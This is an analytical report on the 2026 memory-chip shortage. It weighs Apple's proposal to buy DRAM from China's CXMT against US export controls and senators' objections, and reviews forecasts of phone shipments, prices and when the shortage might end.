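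| Section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation law | CXMT and YMTC | federal purchases of products containing their chips, from December 23, 2027 | Apple may buy the chips, but federal agencies may not buy devices that contain them |

CXMT has been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). No ruling in its lawsuit has been reported. Being listed damages a company's reputation but does not block ordinary commercial sales. If CXMT won, it would lose the label its critics cite most often, but the export rules and Section 5949 would still apply.

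The Entity List controls exports to the companies on it, so Apple can buy a finished, standard chip even from YMTC, as Stanciuc explained. News reports often mistakenly treat the list as a ban on buying. The Next Web, for example, wrote that American buyers would need a licence to purchase from a listed company.

The export rules do limit how closely a buyer can work with its supplier. Kevin Wolf, an export lawyer at Akin Gump, told the Wall Street Journal that Apple could buy CXMT's standard parts and negotiate the price but could not order custom chips. The rules also cover technical conversations. If a chip failed in an iPhone, Apple could reject it but might need a licence to explain the fault in enough detail for CXMT to fix it. Commerce would probably refuse the licence, because its policy is to deny most such requests, according to the Bloomberg report.

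CXMT is therefore subject to some of these limits even though it isn't on the Entity List. A listing would extend them to every controlled item sent to the company. CXMT might then struggle to get American equipment, software or spare parts, and a buyer that had redesigned a product around its memory could run short again. That explains why Apple asked for a guarantee although it didn't need permission to buy.

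Stanciuc concluded that Lutnick had a strong opinion but no way to enforce it. That was true under the rules in force in August, but Lutnick's department maintains the Entity List and could change CXMT's status, so his opposition carried more weight than an ordinary political statement.

If Apple put CXMT memory in iPhones sold in the US, the ban in Section 5949 would mean keeping those phones away from federal buyers from late 2027. Apple could build separate versions, but that would add cost and the risk of a mistake. The government proposed detailed rules for the ban in February 2026.

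### Apple's case

Apple needs more memory, and three companies make nearly all the DRAM it can use. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* pointed out that new plants are several years away. A fourth supplier could help even if it provided only a small share of Apple's chips, because Apple can't ship a phone that is missing a component.

Competition in China strengthens the argument. Xiaomi, one of Apple's rivals there, already buys from CXMT and gets priority. If the US kept Apple from buying CXMT's chips, Chinese phone makers would have a supplier that Apple lacked, and CXMT would still sell every chip it made. If Apple bought standard parts, it also would not need to transfer American technology.

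Apple might also get better terms from its existing suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* describes supply agreements that set the price only after delivery, which favors sellers when prices are rising. If large buyers could turn to CXMT instead, they might get fixed prices again. The exact effect on prices is impossible to determine, according to the article.

The bargaining argument is weaker than the supply argument, at least for now. CXMT has no spare chips, so Samsung has little reason to fear losing Apple's business to it. CXMT also charged as much as its larger rivals, and sometimes more, according to MacRumors. It undercut them when it sold DDR5 to Corsair, but that advantage seems to have disappeared as the shortage worsened. In July, Cook was unsure whether another supplier would lower prices.

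### The opponents' case

Opponents fear that if Apple buys Chinese memory to get through a temporary shortage, it will still depend on Chinese suppliers after the shortage ends. The senators asked whether Apple had considered that Beijing could restrict or cut off the supply of chips. China already has a lot of power over Apple, which makes and sells many of its devices there, so buying Chinese memory for iPhones sold in China would add only a little to that power. But Apple still buys its memory mainly from companies outside China, and the senators want it to continue doing so.

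Their economic objection is about what would happen after the shortage. The senators said that state-owned shareholders held more than 35% of CXMT before it listed on the Shanghai stock exchange in July, and that state money had carried it through years of heavy losses. They compared memory to steel, batteries and shipbuilding, where subsidised Chinese factories pushed prices down until foreign producers closed. The House members added that if American buyers turned to CXMT, its competitors would earn less and invest less in new factories.

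There is little sign of that danger in 2026. CXMT was charging about as much as its rivals and earning a gross margin of almost 90%, so it was not dumping cheap chips. The large makers had already sold their 2027 output, and an order for Chinese iPhones would amount to about 1% of world supply. The risk is greater around 2028, when CXMT hopes to have doubled its capacity and Micron's new Idaho factories should be adding capacity too. If demand from data centres fell at the same time, subsidised competition could do real damage. Bloomberg reports that Micron plans to spend $250 billion on projects in New York, Idaho and Virginia, so it has a lot to lose from a glut.

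The senators also wrote that CXMT sometimes charged more than its competitors, which makes it less likely that Apple would save money by buying from it. This seems to conflict with the warning about artificially cheap chips, but both could be true at different times, since a state-backed company can charge high prices during a shortage, expand with the profits and cut its prices later.

The third fear is that Apple would help pay for China's military. Opponents treat the Pentagon's designation of CXMT as evidence of a military link, while CXMT disputes the designation in court. At average prices, the order estimated above would be worth about $8.5 billion a year. But CXMT already sells all its output, so in the short run it would earn roughly the same without Apple, and the purchase would mostly change who received the chips.

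Apple's reputation as a demanding buyer is a stronger reason for concern. If CXMT's memory passed Apple's tests, other companies might trust it too, which could bring CXMT orders long after the shortage ended. CXMT wants more overseas business, according to Semafor's *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs* (2026). Apple would be its most prominent customer outside China, though not the first large one, since HP and Acer have already tested the market for CXMT's memory.

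### Would limiting the chips to China help?

Using CXMT's chips only in devices sold in China would answer the objections about American users and federal purchases. Few of those phones would reach US government offices, and Apple would not need separate versions for federal buyers. This would also limit Apple's dependence on CXMT, since an interruption there would affect phones for only one market, but Apple's other suppliers might not have spare memory to replace the missing chips.

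The limit would do little about the other objections. The senators pointed out that CXMT would receive the same money and endorsement wherever Apple sold the phones. They also doubted that the limit would last, because Apple could start using a tested part in phones for the rest of the world with a single purchasing decision, according to MacRumors' *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips* (2026).

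The 2022 plan gives the senators some support. Apple meant to start with iPhones sold in China, but Nikkei Asia reported that the company was considering buying up to 40% of the NAND flash for all iPhones from YMTC. Constantin also wrote in July 2026 that Apple was lobbying for permission to use CXMT's chips more widely. The coming federal ban gives Apple a reason to keep Chinese memory out of American devices, but not out of phones sold in Europe or India.

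A promise from Apple would currently be voluntary, because buying standard chips requires no licence to which the government could attach conditions. The administration could still offer to leave CXMT off the Entity List only as long as Apple kept the chips in China and let officials check, but none of the reports of the lobbying describes such an arrangement.

Apple says the plan would free memory for other countries, and this is true for Apple's own phones. Suppose Apple wants to build 100 million phones, 20 million of them for China, but its existing suppliers can provide memory for only 90 million. If CXMT supplied the memory for 10 million of the Chinese phones, Apple could use the memory this freed in phones for other markets and build all 100 million.

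As long as CXMT has no spare capacity, it could supply chips for those 10 million iPhones only by diverting them from customers such as Xiaomi or Tencent. Those companies would then have to buy from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, or make do with less memory. Total supply would grow only if CXMT built more factories, and Micron and the senators are worried about that expansion.

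## Is "crisis" an accurate description?

"Crisis" is a fair word for the memory shortage, but not for the state of Apple's business. Phone shipments fell by a record 22% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, while Apple's revenue rose 12%. Ternus used the word to describe the memory supply and did not say that Apple itself was in trouble. Sina Tech wrote in September that Apple was under heavy pressure in several areas but was not in crisis.

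### A quarter fewer phones

Phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter, about 72 million fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC blamed the cost of memory. Apple's launch schedule may explain a small part of the drop, because Apple released a standard iPhone in September 2025 but not in September 2026.

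IDC and Counterpoint have published new forecasts since Apple's November earnings call. IDC's figures below come from 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), and Counterpoint's from IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026).

| Phone shipments | IDC, December 2 | Counterpoint, November 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −14.0% | −13.9% |
| 2027 | −12.6% | −6% |
| 2028 | +3.1% | +6% |
| 2028 compared with 2025 | about −22% | about −14% |

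The firms' forecasts are nearly identical for 2026 but differ widely for 2027. IDC expects shipments of 953 million phones in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025 and the first total below a billion since 2012. Counterpoint's forecast is milder, but it too has become more pessimistic. Its analyst Yang Wang said the industry had expected 2026 to be the low point, until memory supply turned out to be tighter than anyone had planned for.

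Cheap phones account for the whole expected decline. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, and its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). That drop of 353 million is larger than the 314 million drop IDC expects for the whole market, so shipments of phones above $200 would rise slightly, though some of those will be models that used to sell for less than $200.

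Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. At the industry's average prices, 4 gigabytes of DRAM cost nearly $50 more in the third quarter than a year earlier, which is about a third of the price of a $150 phone. For an iPhone 18 Pro, the extra DRAM costs about $140, or only 12% of the price. Counterpoint expects some buyers of cheap phones to choose a more expensive model, but more of them to keep their old phone longer or buy a refurbished one.

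IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise 16.5% in 2027, to $682, after a rise of 28.7% in 2026. It also expects manufacturers to raise their prices by 10% to 30% (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). The average can mislead because it rises when fewer cheap phones are sold, even if no price changes. If a shop sells 40 phones at $150 and 60 at $700, the average is $480. If it then sells only 20 of the cheap phones and the same number of $700 ones, the average rises 17%, to $562.50.

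IDC's numbers also imply that the world will spend about 13% more on phones in 2027 than in 2025, while buying a quarter fewer. Much of the extra money goes to memory makers. The damage is worst for people who can't afford a more expensive phone and for the companies that supply them. Contract manufacturers, which assemble phones for other brands, have been reducing capacity since the big Android companies cut their orders, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

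Computers are following the same path. IDC's December forecast has PC shipments falling by a double-digit percentage in 2027 as well.

### Michael Dell's warning

Michael Dell, the CEO of Dell Technologies, told the Wall Street Journal in October that the memory shortage was far from over and that supply would get worse in 2027. His company had a record backlog of about $95 billion in AI server orders, and shortages of both HBM and conventional DRAM were delaying deliveries, according to IT之家's *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026).

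He gave the warning within days of the publication of Ternus's interview, but the backlog figure dates from the end of Dell's second fiscal quarter, around the end of July, according to EconoTimes' *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines* (2026). A backlog is also a loose measure of a shortage, because it includes orders that customers don't want until later and grows in any boom, even when parts are plentiful.

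Dell had made the same prediction to investors at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 9. CRN's *Dell CEO Michael Dell* quotes him as calling the shortage "structural". He argued that supply could not have kept up because AI had gone from basic language models to agents in less time than it takes to build a chip factory. He said customers dislike paying more, but getting nothing is much worse for them because then they can't run their business.

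But Dell's company can benefit from a shortage. He told the same investors that it passes on its higher costs and probably gains on competitors when supply is tight. On an earlier call, quoted by IT Channel Oxygen, he said of supply chain trouble that "it's kind of like the Super Bowl for us." Warnings of worse to come also encourage customers to order sooner. At a Dell event in New York on October 20, sales executive David Schmoock urged them to do so, saying late planning could add 60 to 120 days to a project.

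His estimates can also be too high. He has predicted that AI processors will need 625 times as much memory within a couple of years, based on 25 times as much memory per processor and 25 times as many processors. PC Gamer pointed out that he seemed to have used the largest possible memory for future Nvidia systems. With a more realistic amount, memory per processor would grow by a factor of about 7.2, and the total would still grow by a factor of about 180, according to Notebookcheck.

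Early orders may be making the shortage look worse than it is. Dell said he watches for customers who place the same order twice and sees no sign of it. But C.R. Howdyshell, who heads a Dell reseller, told CRN that customers were bringing some purchases forward and that this would affect their spending in 2027. If many buyers are doing the same, part of the demand in 2026 comes from purchases they would otherwise have made the following year.

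The shortage has downsides for Dell, too. Barclays analyst Tim Long downgraded its shares and cut his price target from $603 to $574, partly because of rising memory costs, according to 金融界's *戴尔CEO迈克尔·戴尔称，内存短缺远未结束，约950亿美元AI服务器订单交付受限* (2026).

### Apple compared with its rivals

In April, IDC's Nabila Popal argued that the shortage gave Apple an advantage over Chinese phone makers because it could outspend them on memory. She called this "a luxury many other Chinese players do not have" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *John Ternus, Apple’s new CEO, inherits a rebounding China business*). Apple can do this because it has cash and high margins, and its phones are expensive enough to absorb higher memory prices.

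The forecasts made since then mostly support her. Counterpoint expects Apple's phone shipments to fall just 1% in 2026, while the whole market shrinks by 13.9%. That would increase Apple's market share by about 15%, for example from 20% to 23%. For 2027, Counterpoint expects Apple's shipments to fall 4%, leaving it the largest phone maker by a narrow margin. IDC expects a smaller fall of 2.8% for Apple that year, against 15.8% for Android phones, which would raise the iPhone's market share from about 23% in 2026 to 26% in 2027.

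But Samsung is doing just as well. Counterpoint expects its shipments to fall 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, and credits its wide product range, long relationships with phone networks and ability to make its own components, including memory. Huawei's shipments are on course to rise 12% in 2026, helped by Chinese-made components, although Counterpoint expects them to fall the next year. Companies can therefore get through the shortage with cash or with their own or a protected source of chips. Apple has an advantage over companies that have neither, such as the makers of cheap Android phones.

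Apple's recovery in China is weaker evidence for Popal's argument than it looks. Apple's share there reached 19% in the first quarter of 2026, moving it from fourth place a year earlier to second. Popal herself attributed the recovery to the iPhone 17, including its orange colour, which buyers nicknamed "Hermès Orange". The shortage had barely affected Apple's costs by then, and a popular phone would have gained share without it.

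Counterpoint also sees limits to how long Apple can hold out. Many iPhone owners who were due for a new phone bought one in 2025 or 2026, and higher prices will put off some of the rest. Li (2026), in *Apple's record holiday sales outlook faces costly test from memory inflation*, wrote that the issue for investors had moved from sales to how much of Apple's growth it could turn into profit. Apple has a serious cost problem, but it is also having its best year ever for revenue.

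### Ternus's interest, and everyone else's

Ternus used the word "crisis" while defending Apple's freedom to buy Chinese memory, so his description is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence is that people with no stake in the argument had been using the word for months. Gordon wrote of a "memory crisis" in April, and IDC's analysts put the phrase in a headline in August (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). IDC sells market research and may benefit from a dramatic headline, but it gains nothing if Apple buys from CXMT.

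Micron's account is more telling because the company lobbied against Apple's plan, and saying that the shortage was mild or nearly over would have helped its case. But around the beginning of October it said the shortage would get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to a Computerworld article excerpted in LampLighter's *Micron* (2026). Micron does have its own reason to emphasize scarcity, since nervous customers sign long contracts at high prices. Still, its customers seem to believe it, since they had already committed to most of its supply for 2027.

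The chip industry's trade group, SEMI, had a reason to play down the shortage. In a letter to senior US officials, it warned that any attempt to steer prices or production would make the shortage worse, and asked the government to let companies keep signing long-term supply deals. It still proposed tax credits to help consumers with the higher prices of phones and laptops, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*. Such credits would help SEMI's members sell chips, but the group probably wouldn't have proposed them if it thought consumers were coping.

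Memory makers have had a good year in 2026, not a crisis. Micron's chief executive welcomed "much higher prices", according to a post quoted by LampLighter. CXMT, the smallest of the four big DRAM makers, made a gross profit of about $16 billion in the third quarter, judging by its margin and market share. Apple's was about $55 billion, on more than six times CXMT's revenue.

### When will it end?

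Forecasts for the end of the shortage range from late 2027 to 2030 or later.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | by September 4 | supply meets demand at the end of 2027 at the earliest | Sina Tech |
| Kearney, a consulting firm | by September 4 | shortage until at least 2030 | Sina Tech |
| Micron's chief executive | early October | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026 | 金融界 |
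| SK Hynix's chief executive | by October 21 | shortage until 2030 | 金融界 |
| Michael Dell | October | no large increase in capacity until 2029 or 2030 | IT之家 |
| IDC | December 2 | relief in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | 快科技 |

Three of the four latest dates come from companies that sell memory or the machines that contain it. These companies have a commercial interest in the forecast, but they may still be right, since they see their customers' orders before anyone else does. Among the forecasters in the table without such an interest, only Kearney expects the shortage to last until 2030.

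Michael Dell based his date on the time it takes to build a factory, which he put at about four years. That reasoning works for factories started after the shortage took hold, but it leaves out those already under way, such as Micron's first Idaho plant, which should add most of its output in 2028. A 2030 date therefore also depends on data centre demand growing fast enough to use up that memory, which may well happen but can't be predicted from construction times.

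IDC's date fits the Idaho schedule, and IDC does not sell memory. It estimates that multi-year agreements and AI orders already take up about half of available capacity, so phone makers would be slow to benefit even if new factories opened early. Counterpoint's forecast of late 2027 is, along with Kearney's, the oldest in the table, and it now looks optimistic. Counterpoint has since said that memory supply is tighter than it expected and that there is no sign of data centres leaving more capacity for phones.

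CXMT's planned expansion could help a little sooner. Some of the benefit would reach buyers outside China, because every chip that Xiaomi gets from CXMT is one it no longer has to buy from Samsung or SK Hynix. TechRadar's *Chinese chipmaker could hugely ramp up RAM production in 2028* is therefore probably too pessimistic in saying that the expansion is unlikely to do much for the average consumer because most of the chips will stay in China.

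Prices for phone memory have shown no sign of falling since November. Counterpoint expects LPDDR prices to rise again in early 2027, and Ternus told investors that Apple's memory prices would keep rising after December. Between August and December, IDC lowered its estimate of the fall in 2026 phone shipments from 16.7% to 14%, a difference of about 35 million phones, but raised its estimate of the increase in the average phone price from 27.6% to 28.7%.
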